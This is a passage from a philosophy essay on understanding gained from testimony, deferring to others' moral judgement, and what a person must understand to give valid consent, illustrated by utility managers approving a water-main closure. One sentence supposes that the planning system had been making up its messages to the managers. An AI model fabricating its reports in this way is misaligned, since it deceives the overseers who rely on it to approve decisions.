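If what the hearer brings matters so much, we need to ask how much her own thinking contributed, not only whether she relied on a speaker. Boyd takes up this question in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. She calls testimony *predominantly deferential* when the hearer relies almost entirely on the speaker, as when someone who knows nothing about the painter Frida Kahlo hears that Kahlo died in 1954. Testimony is *cooperative* when the hearer's existing beliefs and reasons play a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to know or understand.

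In Boyd's main example, Sascha thinks it wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, his sister tells him that he shouldn't, since cuttlefish are really smart. Sascha understands why at once. His sister says one sentence and he says nothing, though Boyd's word "cooperative" may suggest a discussion. Discussion is still a good way to gain understanding, since a hearer who can ask questions can find where the explanation connects with something she already grasps.

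A critic might say that Sascha's sister only told him a fact about cuttlefish and that he inferred the rest himself, so her telling him was a *basis* for his understanding but not its *source*. Boyd answers that a speaker can still be the source when the hearer's own reasons provide some of the justification. Boyd's test is whether the hearer would lose her understanding if she stopped trusting the speaker. In one example, Sarah knows why she mustn't hit her sister, and her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong. Boyd thinks that if Sarah stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would no longer understand why hitting her brother is wrong. By contrast, a logic student who finds a proof after her professor suggests a method would keep her understanding even if she learned that the professor hadn't been listening.

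Sarah's case is doubtful, because once she has noticed that her brother feels pain as her sister does, she hardly needs her mother's word for it. But the test is useful for the managers' cases. Suppose they learn that the planning system has been making up its messages. Nora has nothing left. Idris knows that pipe B was supposed to matter, but not what to ask about it. Petra can no longer trust either of her figures, but she still sees that the closure's safety depends on how they compare, so she knows which two figures to get from somebody else.

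Depending on a speaker also changes who has to answer for the belief. Hazlett says that a hearer who takes a speaker's word for something may "pass the buck" to the speaker when asked for evidence, and may blame the speaker if it turns out to be wrong. He thinks the same can hold for understanding gained from an explanation. This is fair for someone reading a historian, but it suits an overseer badly. If an inquiry asks Petra why a slow closure seemed safe and she refers it to Tomas, the inquiry has to rely on the person whose request she was there to judge. And if the explanation came from the planning system, it isn't clear whom she could blame.

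### When the proposer knows far more

Tomas can certainly give Petra knowledge-that, such as that the closure is safe, even if she has never thought about pressure in a moving column of water. Whether he can also give her knowledge-why depends on how well she understands the word "surge". Some philosophers think a hearer can borrow a term's meaning from the speaker. Boyd doubts that this works when the hearer understands too little, as when a physicist describes a paper on the early universe to a layperson. Petra needs at least the idea of a jump in pressure. If she thinks Tomas is talking about demand, she has not learned his reason.

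Tomas could also tell her the engineering. If water moving at one metre a second stops suddenly in a steel main, the pressure rises by about ten bar, roughly the pressure under 100 metres of water. The full rise occurs if the valve closes before a pressure wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back. The wave travels about a kilometre a second, so the round trip in a three-kilometre pipe takes about six seconds. Ten minutes is a hundred times longer. Petra could believe all of this and, like Burnyeat's schoolboy, still not understand it.

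He would do better to start from something she already grasps. Boyd remarks that teachers often do this, and that students sometimes "just get it" without any explicit reasoning. Petra may have heard the pipes at home bang when a washing machine snaps its valve shut. If Tomas says that pipe A would do the same, with a couple of hundred tonnes of water in it, she can see that a faster closure would be worse and that a slower flow would help. She has gained real understanding by listening, but only of the direction of these effects. She doesn't know whether closing the valve over one minute would be safe, and if Tomas told her that ten seconds was plenty, she would have to take his word for it.

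He can tell Petra a limit, for example that the valve must take at least two minutes to close. This gives her a reversal condition that she could never have worked out herself, and she can use it to refuse a contractor who plans to close the valve in thirty seconds. For an approver who knows much less than the proposer, such a limit may be the most useful thing anyone can tell her, but it is still only knowledge-that. On a main thirty kilometres long, the wave would take a minute to travel there and back, and two minutes might no longer be slow enough. Petra would apply the old limit there just as confidently, unless somebody had also told her which pipes it was for.

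The limit also came from Tomas, who wants to close the valve. Both the limit and the contractor's demand figure would be better coming from somebody with no stake in the closure.

### Understanding divided among reviewers

When no single person knows enough, an institution may divide the review. Suppose the utility sends the closure to a demand forecaster, an engineer who knows the pipes, and a water quality specialist. Each understands one part well and takes the others' parts on trust. Perhaps the panel understands why the closure is safe, even if no member does.

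Philosophers asked the same question about knowledge before they asked it about understanding. Some hold a *summative* view, on which a group knows something only if most or all of its members do. Others think a group can know what none of its members knows. John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how others arrived at particular numbers in it. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the real knower is the group.

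This is harder to say of understanding, because understanding is supposed to lie in the connections between facts, and dividing the work can leave those out. Suppose that any flow above 90 litres a second through pipe B would stir up old sediment and turn the water brown. The forecaster reports that demand will peak at 95, which is normal for the time of year. The engineer notes that pipe B can carry 100. The water-quality officer tests the water at today's flow and finds it clean. All three reports are true and all three reviewers sign, but the next morning the district has brown water. The panel had all the information it needed to foresee this, but nobody had compared 95 with 90.

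The utility could change the procedure so that the forecaster sends the figure to both colleagues and either can refuse. This panel would give the right answer at any level of demand, approving closures when demand is 90 or below and refusing them when it is higher, although each member would still know only one part. Judged by Hills's abilities, the panel would do much of what a person who understood would do. It would draw the right conclusion in new cases, and its members could together give the reasons if asked.

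A pessimist like Zagzebski, who holds that a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding, would presumably say that nobody here understands the closure. A summative view implies the same. Someone who judges understanding by what the possessor can do has reason to credit the panel with understanding, at least for the questions its procedure covers. But that range is limited, which is the panel's weakness. Suppose the fire brigade opens a hydrant during the closure and draws another 15 litres a second. The forecaster doesn't predict fires, and the other two are waiting for the forecaster's figure. One person who saw how the three parts fit together might have thought of the hydrant, or at least known whom to call when she heard the sirens.

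She wouldn't need to be an expert in any of the parts. A chair who knew the three figures, and which of them had to stay below which, could have stopped the closure that turned the water brown. The experts can tell her the figures and explain the comparisons in a few minutes, because she already knows how to compare two numbers. She would still depend on them for the limit of 90, as Petra depends on Tomas for his two minutes. But she would be the only person in the room whose job was to look at how the parts fit together. If nobody on a panel has that job, the panel can approve a bad closure without any member making a mistake.

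## Whether it is enough to act on someone else's moral judgement

An approver can trust all the figures and still not know whether an action ought to go ahead. Suppose that repairing pipe A this week means cutting off the water to a street of forty houses for six hours overnight. If the utility waits a month for a temporary main, the repair won't cut anyone off, but there is a small chance that the pipe will burst first and leave the whole district without water for a day. Petra trusts the engineers' figures for the length of the closure and the chance of a burst. She still has to judge whether it is fair to make forty households bear a certain loss so that thousands avoid an unlikely one. She leans towards waiting but isn't sure, so she asks Ruth, a retired manager, who says it would be fair to go ahead. Petra believes her and approves the closure.

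Philosophers call a person's word on a question of right and wrong *moral testimony*, and Ruth's is "pure" because she gives no reasons. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Many people, including Howell, feel there would be something wrong with depending on such an app, though hardly anyone minds depending on a phone to find a restaurant.

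Howell defines deference as forming and keeping a belief because somebody else believes it. If Ruth's answer had led Petra to see for herself why the closure was fair, Petra would not have deferred. He thinks some moral deference is harmless, such as giving up meat on the word of a friend who knows more about which animals can suffer, because that means relying on the friend only for facts. It is more troubling to ask a priest how to weigh honesty against respect for one's parents, and most troubling to take a new value from him. Petra's question is like the one about honesty and parents, because she and Ruth care about the same things but Petra doesn't know how to weigh them.

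### Eleanor

Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives the best-known example in this debate. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*, which for Hills means understanding why a moral statement is true. She couldn't say whether it is also wrong to eat eggs, or a deer killed by a car.

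In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives two reasons why moral understanding matters. A person who has it can judge other cases correctly, and she can perform *morally worthy* actions, which are right actions done for the reasons that make them right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. Eleanor is in the same position when she turns down a steak.

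Hills thinks that trusting pure moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not copy her. Similarly, a poor judge of moral questions may do better to find a good judge and do what that person says.

A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that Eleanor's friend gives her knowledge at best, but points out that Eleanor would not understand any better if she ignored her friend. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, quotes Hills's view that taking the friend's word as a basis for belief is at best worthless, because Eleanor needs to base her belief on the reasons anyway, and at worst makes her less likely to do so. That danger is real for someone who, like Eleanor, stops thinking once she has an answer, but it is a reason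 to think after asking rather than to refuse to ask.

### Character, feeling and autonomy

Other philosophers share the unease about Eleanor but explain it differently. One possible explanation is that nobody can tell who is reliable on moral questions. Howell answers this with the case of a man who has lost his memory. If the man discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it now. If he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief for that reason, even though he has no cause to suspect that his former self lied or judged worse than he does now. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people find moral deference suspicious because the person deferring relies on someone no better placed to judge. That may be true of Eleanor's friend, but it isn't true of Ruth if she judges such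 cases better than Petra.

Howell thinks that deferring to someone else's moral judgement is often right, and that the fault lies in the person who defers. As Hills summarises his view, virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. Someone who has to ask whether to help the needy may lack the feelings that would have made the answer clear. Once told, she may know that helping is right without wanting to help, or without connecting the answer to her other beliefs. Hills replies that the same can happen to someone who trusts her own intuition, and that a person can later connect a belief she took from someone else to the rest of her beliefs.

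Enoch (2014) suggests in *A defense of moral deference* that people expect moral judgements to come with emotions, and that the emotions should respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong. Eleanor may be sorry that she did wrong by eating meat but feel nothing about what happens to the animals. Guy Fletcher has defended a similar view.

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that testimony can justify some feelings. By "approval" he means a warm feeling, not permission for an action. Suppose a very reliable friend tells you she saw someone do something wrong. You have more reason to disapprove than if she had said only that she saw someone do something, or if she were less reliable. Wodak infers that her word gives you some reason to disapprove, and that the word of an extremely reliable friend can give you a strong one. If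 he is right, Petra could reasonably feel good about the closure on Ruth's word. But she would be feeling good about its fairness in general, whereas Enoch describes a response to particular features.

Another explanation is that adults ought to be autonomous and make up their own minds. But Eleanor chose whom to ask and whether to believe that person. As Fritz notes, if people can freely decide to adopt any belief, that includes somebody else's.

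### Everybody's job

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that none of these explanations works. Her main evidence is that people often rely on their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them, and few philosophers object. For example, many people think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the same five, and they struggle to explain the difference. So missing understanding can't be the problem with deference. Missing feeling can't be the problem either, since someone unmoved by a disaster in a distant country can properly judge that it is terrible. An ideally wise person wouldn't judge by gut feeling either, and a person who follows an intuition she can't explain seems no more autonomous than one who chooses a good adviser. Fileva says people object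 specifically to relying on *other people's* understanding or feelings.

Fileva's own explanation is a practice she calls *collective moral governance*. In much of the West, people treat finding out what is right as a job for every competent adult, much like taking part in politics. Each person has a duty to contribute her arguments and intuitions, because anyone may notice something that the others have missed. People are content, however, to leave physics to physicists. So there is a presumption against moral deference, which a good reason can overturn, but none against letting a friend work out the tip. Fileva allows that a community that follows a scripture or its elders may see nothing wrong with moral deference. She thinks such communities run a risk, since an authority may be selfish, and even a wise one can't take in every point of view.

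According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), however, people who trust themselves too much and never accept another person's word about what matters morally can make it harder for a group to deliberate at all.

Fileva's comparison with intuition fits private decisions better than it fits Petra's. If Petra told an inquiry that the closure had felt fair and that she could say no more, the forty households would hardly be happier than if she had said that Ruth told her it was fair. They expect an official to give reasons, so a lack of understanding may be a large part of what is wrong when an approver defers to someone else's judgement.

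The idea of a shared job does fit an approver well, though. In a footnote, Fileva imagines that she is reviewing a manuscript and knows that the other reviewer is a better judge of it than she is. It would still be inappropriate for her to just adopt the other's verdict, because the editor presumably wants two judgements and would get only one. If Ruth had proposed the closure, and Petra's job was to give a second opinion for the residents' sake, Petra would have the same reason not to copy her. But Ruth has retired, and nobody else was going to consult her.

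### The risk of getting it wrong

Enoch defends moral deference despite the unease about it. In an example that Fritz retells, emotion easily sways Enoch's views about military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. Enoch has often disagreed with the colleague at first and later come round to the colleague's view. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If he supports a war against his colleague's judgement, he knowingly runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust one. Enoch concludes in his abstract that a person who defers to a moral expert may deserve admiration for it, and that morality sometimes requires her to defer.

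Suppose Petra has disagreed with Ruth about ten past closures and, after long thought, has concluded that Ruth was right about eight. If their next ten disagreements go the same way, Petra will make eight wrong decisions by following her own first judgement and two by following Ruth's. When they agree, it makes no difference whom she follows. Anyone who tells Petra to decide for herself has to explain why doing so is worth six extra wrong decisions. She might accept those mistakes if they affected only her, but here they would affect other people. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, says that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be "unjustified recklessness".

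The figure of eight out of ten depends on Petra's own later judgement of who was right. Sarah McGrath has argued that this makes moral experts hard to identify, because a person can check an adviser's moral answers only by doing moral reasoning herself. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people can check their own reliability only in the same way, so the difficulty gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement.

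Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects Enoch's premise and denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. He thinks people who tried to avoid it would need an unpleasant motive that Michael Smith calls "moral fetishism", which is roughly caring about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, instead of about the people and things that make it right. But Petra needn't have that motive. She may ask Ruth because she cares about the households and can't tell what would be fair to them. In an example from Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but can recognise only blatant cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him other men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Peter seems to care about sexism itself, not just about being in the right.

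### Ordinary advice

Sliwa thinks that examples like Eleanor's make moral testimony look stranger than it is. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. All of them ask someone whose judgement they trust, and nobody finds this disturbing. They have good reason to ask. The person asking may be biased; the couple, for instance, stand to save money. The adviser may also be better at telling, say, teasing from bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

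Hills distinguishes taking advice, in which a person weighs what she has heard and decides for herself, from simply believing what she is told, which Hills warns against. Sliwa answers that a biased person may need to do the latter, because she may talk herself out of the right answer if she thinks the matter over again. A manager whose bonus depended on finishing the repair this year would do well to accept a "no" from Ruth without reopening the question.

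Sliwa argues that Eleanor goes wrong because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and she would have believed the opposite if she had asked another friend. In the same way, someone buying a possible Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by believing one of the experts who disagree about it. Eleanor may also have a bad motive, such as wanting to fit in with her friends.

Fileva thinks this leaves little room for good deference, because something is wrong with a person who has to ask when the answer is obvious, and one person's word can't settle a controversial question. But many questions, including the one about the wedding, are neither obvious nor famously disputed. Petra's question may be another, though she can't assume so. If other experienced managers would be evenly split on closing the street, Ruth's word is no better a basis for the decision than the word of Eleanor's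 friend, unless Petra has reason to think Ruth judges better than the rest.

### What moral understanding is of

Sliwa also disputes Hills's account of what deference leaves out. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account, based on the abilities to explain and draw conclusions, is too narrow. It leaves out, among other things, the importance of first-hand experience. For example, a manager who once spent a night with a sick baby and no water might recognise an unfair closure at once, even if she explained badly why it was unfair.

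In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) asks what people understand when they have moral understanding. Hills's answer is that they understand why some moral statement is true. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. He knows this would be wrong and can explain that he could never justify it to the patients who need the medicine. But he doesn't see this as any reason against doing it, and he concludes that he should go ahead. He differs from someone who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then gives in to greed. The manager understands why the price rise is wrong, but not how its being wrong bears on what he should do.

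A person can also have moral understanding that isn't Hills's kind. Dishaw borrows Sliwa's example of Anna, a journalist who is going to a dangerous place and doesn't know what to tell her family. Suppose she decides that she ought to lie, when in fact she ought to tell the truth. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. Yet she sees that the dishonesty counts against lying and that her parents' sleepless nights count against telling the truth. Dishaw says that Anna understands how these considerations bear on what to do, and that people often have this sort of moral understanding.

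This is close to what an approver needs, since she has to decide whether to let something happen. Before Petra called Ruth, she already saw that the six hours without water counted against the closure and that the risk of a burst counted for it. She relied on Ruth only to judge which mattered more. Another manager might never have noticed that the forty households had any claim on the utility, and he would have relied on Ruth for the whole judgement. Suppose a resident calls the afternoon before the closure to say that her husband uses a dialysis machine at home, which needs running water. Petra sees that this counts heavily against closing the street and that Ruth's answer didn't take it into account, so she calls Ruth again, whereas the other manager might go ahead on the old answer.

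### Credit for a good decision

Suppose Ruth was right and the closure was fair. Then Petra's decision was as good for the district as Ruth's would have been. Petra's inability to explain it fully did not make the residents worse off. If she had followed her own leaning and waited, she would have made a worse decision, though one that was more her own.

Whether Petra deserves credit is a separate question. Hills would give her less credit than Ruth, because Petra did not act on her own grasp of what made the closure fair. Sliwa would credit Petra for recognising that Ruth was more likely to be right and for asking her, and thinks it odd to worry about how much more she might have earned. A poor swimmer who sees a child drowning and calls for a stronger swimmer has done what she should, and nobody complains that she didn't jump in. Hills and Sliwa needn't disagree, since Hills is judging how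 Petra saw the closure and Sliwa is judging how she dealt with her uncertainty.

If Petra had approved the closure on a whim, the decision would have been just as good, but she would have deserved blame for risking other people's water. If she had followed Ruth carefully and Ruth had turned out to be wrong, the decision would have been bad even though Petra reached it responsibly. She still could not have excused herself by saying that Ruth told her to do it. Sliwa describes a woman who always asks her mother for moral advice so that she can blame her mother when things go wrong, and says that this woman isn't really asking for advice.

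So Petra's yes is a considered judgement, but mainly a judgement that Ruth is right. That may be enough if the utility only wants the best available answer, provided Petra says she relied on Ruth's judgement. If the utility wants Petra's view as a check on Ruth's, she hasn't provided that check.

Knutzen adds that it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on somebody's word than to form it that way. There is nothing wrong with believing for twenty years, on a friend's word, that arctic foxes range over a certain area, but it is disappointing if somebody still believes after twenty years that hunting them to extinction is wrong only because a friend once said so. Petra had to decide about the street that week, but she has time before the next such decision. She could ask Ruth which consideration had been decisive, go back over the closures they disagreed about, and try to predict Ruth's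 answer before calling her. If she never does, the utility can count on good decisions about such streets only while Ruth is available to advise her.

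## What a person must understand to give permission

Petra could rely on Ruth to weigh the two sides of the street closure, but she had to understand some things herself. The most detailed account of what it takes to give permission comes from the study of consent, especially in medicine. Philosophers call consent *valid* when it waives the person's right.

Everyone in the debate agrees that a yes given in complete ignorance isn't valid. If a doctor asks to take some blood and her patient thinks she is asking whether the traffic was bad, his yes doesn't permit her to do anything. Philosophers disagree about how much more a person must understand.

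### What trial participants understand

People who join a trial of a new drug normally receive an explanation of its purpose, procedures and risks, and then sign a form. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* pools studies of how well people understood this explanation, with up to 79 studies for a single question. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 75% understood the nature of the study. Only 67% understood the risks and side effects, 63% knew that the trial was comparing treatments, and 55% could name at least one risk. These averages are rough, and some questions are harder than others. For example, naming a risk from memory is harder than recognising one on a list. But in a trial that matched the averages, at most 55% of participants could have understood everything they agreed to.

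*The reality of informed consent*, a later review, found lower comprehension and concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of their consent. Patients also commonly misunderstand the purpose of a trial. Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed American cancer patients taking part in trials and found that 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their cancer, while another 40% weren't sure.

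The philosophers Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, describe a standard view that valid consent requires a person to understand the information researchers have a duty to give her. A great many research participants don't understand this information, so on this view they have not validly consented. Most people think it is a very serious wrong to experiment on competent adults without their consent. Anyone who holds the standard view should therefore want much medical research to stop until the problem is fixed, but hardly anybody has called for this.

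Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked a panel of experts to agree on the facts that people must understand before they join a biobank, which stores human samples for research. The researchers then told the panel that a third of potential participants still didn't understand all of these facts after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were now unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them. Either these experts were willing to tolerate a serious wrong or they had set the standard too high.

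### How much each account requires

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set a high standard for consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They think that a person giving consent must authorise the action autonomously, as her own informed decision. According to Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, they therefore require her to understand the nature of the action, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. On their view, she can learn these things from any source, so a doctor who needs an operation may not need her surgeon to explain them.

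Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), see consent as a way of permitting limited actions that would otherwise breach a person's rights, rather than mainly as a way of exercising autonomy. They think it requires successful communication. As Dougherty reads them, a patient must understand what the doctor has a duty to tell her, which makes their standard about as demanding as Faden and Beauchamp's. But they may require less, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* credits them with an argument that patients need only be able to find out about risks easily if they suspect abuse.

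Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, also start from the idea that consent waives rights, but they require much less understanding. In their view, a person must understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

The last of these needs explaining, because people can describe any action in countless ways. A doctor who takes blood is "doing something to someone's body", and she is also moving the tip of a steel cylinder at a certain speed in a certain direction. Millum and Bromwich think the relevant description is the one that specifies how the two people's rights will change. The patient must understand that the doctor will put a needle into his arm and remove some blood, because she would wrong him if she did those things without permission. If he thinks she is an artist who wants to "draw" his blood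 in a sketchbook, he hasn't consented. He doesn't have to know why she wants the blood or whether he will bruise.

Dougherty distinguishes two requirements that the other accounts treat as one. A person meets the *description* requirement if she has a basic understanding of what the other person is going to do. She meets the *context* requirement if she understands the action's purpose, risks and benefits and has similar information about the alternatives. Faden and Beauchamp require both, while Millum and Bromwich require only the description. Dougherty has doubts about the description requirement but defends the context requirement.

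None of these accounts requires much understanding in the sense epistemologists usually mean. Dougherty quotes Tom Walker's remark that writers on consent generally take a patient to understand what a doctor will do to him if he *knows* what she will do. Someone who can name a drug's main side effect would pass the usual test even if she had no idea how the drug caused it. So even the most demanding of these philosophers mostly require a person to know a list of facts, each of which she could know in the way Nora knows that the closure is safe.

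### A patient who thinks the drug is safe

Millum and Bromwich begin with a case they call Misconceived Consent. Miguel has advanced lung cancer and has nearly run out of treatments. His doctor, Dr Llewellyn, tells him about the first stage of a trial of an experimental vaccine. She gives him a form that sets out the risks, talks him through the main points, and leaves him time to ask questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. "Risks?" he says. "I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!"

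On Faden and Beauchamp's view, Miguel's consent isn't valid, however careful Dr Llewellyn was, because he did not understand the risks. Manson and O'Neill, as Dougherty reads them, would have to agree, because she did not succeed in communicating the risks to him. Millum and Bromwich's account implies that his consent is valid, because he knew that he was giving permission, how to give it, and that she would inject him with the vaccine.

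Millum and Bromwich defend this with two versions of the case. In one, the vaccine has a risk that no scientist knows about. Dr Llewellyn tells Miguel about the known risks and warns him that there may be others, and he agrees to have it. His consent seems valid, because otherwise nobody could consent to try a new drug. In the other version, Dr Llewellyn knows about the extra risk and hides it from him, and his consent seems invalid. Miguel understands the same things in both versions, so his understanding can't explain the difference. They conclude that the difference lies in what Dr Llewellyn did, which was to take control of his decision by hiding the risk.

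This is a good argument that a person doesn't need to know every risk, but it doesn't show that he can give permission without knowing of any. In both versions Miguel knows about some of the risks and knows there may be more, whereas in the original story he thinks there are none.

Dougherty tests this with a case in which mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a collapsed shelter. A medic could pull him out now, with a 50% chance of paralysing him. She could wait for engineers, who would get him out safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter would collapse further and kill him first. Or she could prop the shelter up with a beam, which would crush his foot. They share no language, but the medic manages to convey with gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

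The refugee understands that the medic is going to move him, and she has hidden nothing from him. Yet Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up isn't enough to justify moving him, because the refugee knows nothing of the paralysis or of the other options. A child can't validly consent to a serious operation, even if the surgeon has done everything possible to help the child decide. In the same way, Dougherty argues, a person may know too little to consent even if nobody is at fault. Since the medic can't get valid consent, she must do whatever is best for the refugee, as she would if he were unconscious.

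Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee's consent is valid but that the medic owes him more than respect for his rights. They make a similar argument about Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. They agree that enrolling him seems wrong. Billy may understand enough to waive his rights, but researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and this duty grows with the stakes. The duty is weak in a low-risk biobank, which may be why Beskow and Weinfurt's experts were willing to relent.

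So both sides agree that the doctor should not operate on Billy until Billy has paid attention. They disagree about whether going ahead would violate his rights or only fail to take proper care of him. In the refugee's case, Dougherty's answer seems better. If the medic moved him and he was paralysed, it would be strange to say he had given her permission to take that risk.

Dougherty doesn't require people to understand everything they ought to be told, either. Bromwich and Millum's *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013) describes Dawn, who signs up for a low-risk asthma study. She gets bored with the consent form within two minutes, goes back to daytime television, and later tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be valid. Dougherty would probably agree, because he thinks people who choose not to read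 information they were properly given are responsible for their own ignorance, at least about lesser matters.

He also thinks that a person who tries and fails to follow the details can accept the risk, as long as she knows roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. Miguel can't have accepted a risk that he thought did not exist. Dr Llewellyn may have been blameless in giving him the first injection, but she now knows about his mistake, so on Dougherty's view she can't rely on his signature for a second.

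### Which needle?

In Millum and Bromwich's Big Needle case, Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a muscle sample from Vincent's arm. The consent form accurately describes the needle, and she offers to show him the equipment, but he is squeamish and doesn't look. "May I insert a needle into your arm?" she asks. Vincent pictures the thin hypodermic needle doctors use to take blood, and he says yes. She uses a gun needle, which is so wide that he would have refused if he had seen it.

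What Vincent pictured doesn't settle what he agreed to. If Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car, and he imagines a red Corvette, she has still told him where she is, even though her car is a white Mini. What counts, for Millum and Bromwich, is the kind of needle each of them took the request to be about. Vincent has permitted only what falls within both of their readings:

| What Vincent took "needle" to cover | What Dr Al-Bishi meant | What Vincent permitted |
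|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | The gun needle |
| Only a hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle |
| Only a hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

If Dr Al-Bishi had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, she may have done nothing wrong even in the last case. Millum and Bromwich still think it matters whether the consent was valid, because some mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Someone who agrees to give away her lawn blower because she misheard the request as one for her lawn mower has grounds to ask for it back.

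Faden and Beauchamp's standard is harder for Dr Al-Bishi to meet. As Millum and Bromwich describe it, a person must understand every fact that would sway his decision, so Vincent's consent is invalid because he didn't know the needle's size. Millum and Bromwich reply that this standard would make too many consents invalid. Suppose Miguel is terrified of beards and would have refused to join the trial if he had known that the lead researcher had one. It seems absurd to call his consent invalid for that reason. Dougherty doesn't discuss Vincent, but he could say that Vincent is responsible for not knowing the needle's size because he chose not to look at it.

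Both accounts so far assume that Vincent must at least know what kind of thing the doctor will do. Dougherty tests that assumption with a case in which Taylor asks Cameron for permission to spring a surprise, without saying what it will be, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented, but has almost no idea what Taylor will do.

A defender of the description requirement can say that Cameron has a rough idea of what a friendly surprise involves. If Taylor threw a punch, Cameron could fairly complain that this wasn't part of the agreement. Dougherty then imagines a surprise that Cameron could not have had in mind. Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl up by themselves, which Cameron never knew was possible. It is somewhat tempting to say that Cameron consented even to that. A defender could still insist that Cameron did not consent to this particular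 act, and that it is permissible only because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards the defender, but he accepts the description requirement only tentatively because he thinks the two sides are so evenly matched.

### What the doctor left out

Dougherty's prostate case is easier to judge but harder to explain. A physician recommends removing a patient's prostate but doesn't mention that the operation will make the patient sterile. The patient, who isn't willing to become sterile, signs the consent form and has the operation.

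The patient's consent can count as invalid on all four accounts, but for different reasons. Faden and Beauchamp can say that he didn't understand a consequence that mattered to his decision. For Manson and O'Neill, the reason is that the physician never communicated it. On Millum and Bromwich's view, the patient understood enough, because he knew that the surgeon would remove his prostate. If the physician knew about the sterility and kept quiet, his fault was controlling the patient's decision. Millum and Bromwich say the same about a real experiment of 1963, in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected 22 chronically ill patients with live cancer cells and told them only that it was a test of their immunity.

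Dougherty agrees that the physician's silence makes the consent invalid, but not that the physician must have controlled anyone. In his view, a physician has a duty to put his patient in a good enough position to decide, and he can't justify an operation with consent he got by failing in that duty. The two explanations give different answers if the physician was careless and had never learned that the operation causes sterility. Millum and Bromwich hold that this physician fails in his professional duty to know his field, but that his ignorance doesn't make the consent invalid, because he couldn't have used a fact he didn't know. Dougherty holds that the consent is still invalid, because anyone who performs the operation ought to know what it does.

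### From consent to approval

Suppose Nora owns a cottage with its own water pipe. A plumber asks to shut the pipe off for 36 hours, adding that it's safe, and she says yes without asking anything. On the minimal view, her consent is clearly valid, because she knows that she is giving permission, how she could have refused, and what he is going to do. She knows the same three things about closing pipe A at work. If the cottage's taps ran dry, she would have only herself to blame, but if the district's did, its residents could fairly ask why she hadn't found out more.

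People who decide for one particular person fall between these two cases. When a patient is unconscious, doctors may turn to a *proxy*, someone with the authority to consent for him. Dawn did nothing terrible by skimming the form for her own asthma study, because the risks were hers and she was free to stay ignorant about them. If she skimmed a form about her unconscious father and went back to the television, she would let him down, even though she knew no less than she did about her own study.

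The reason is that different kinds of yes serve different purposes. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that the purposes of consent help to settle when it is valid. On what he takes to be the usual view, its central purpose is to give people control over who may enter their own lives. He thinks it also makes possible a valuable relationship in which two people both understand that each treats the other's consent as a limit on what they may do. Neither purpose explains why the utility needs a duty manager's yes. Petra has power over the pipe for the sake of the people who drink the water, not to give her control over her own life or a better relationship with the contractor. What she must understand therefore depends on what those people need from her.

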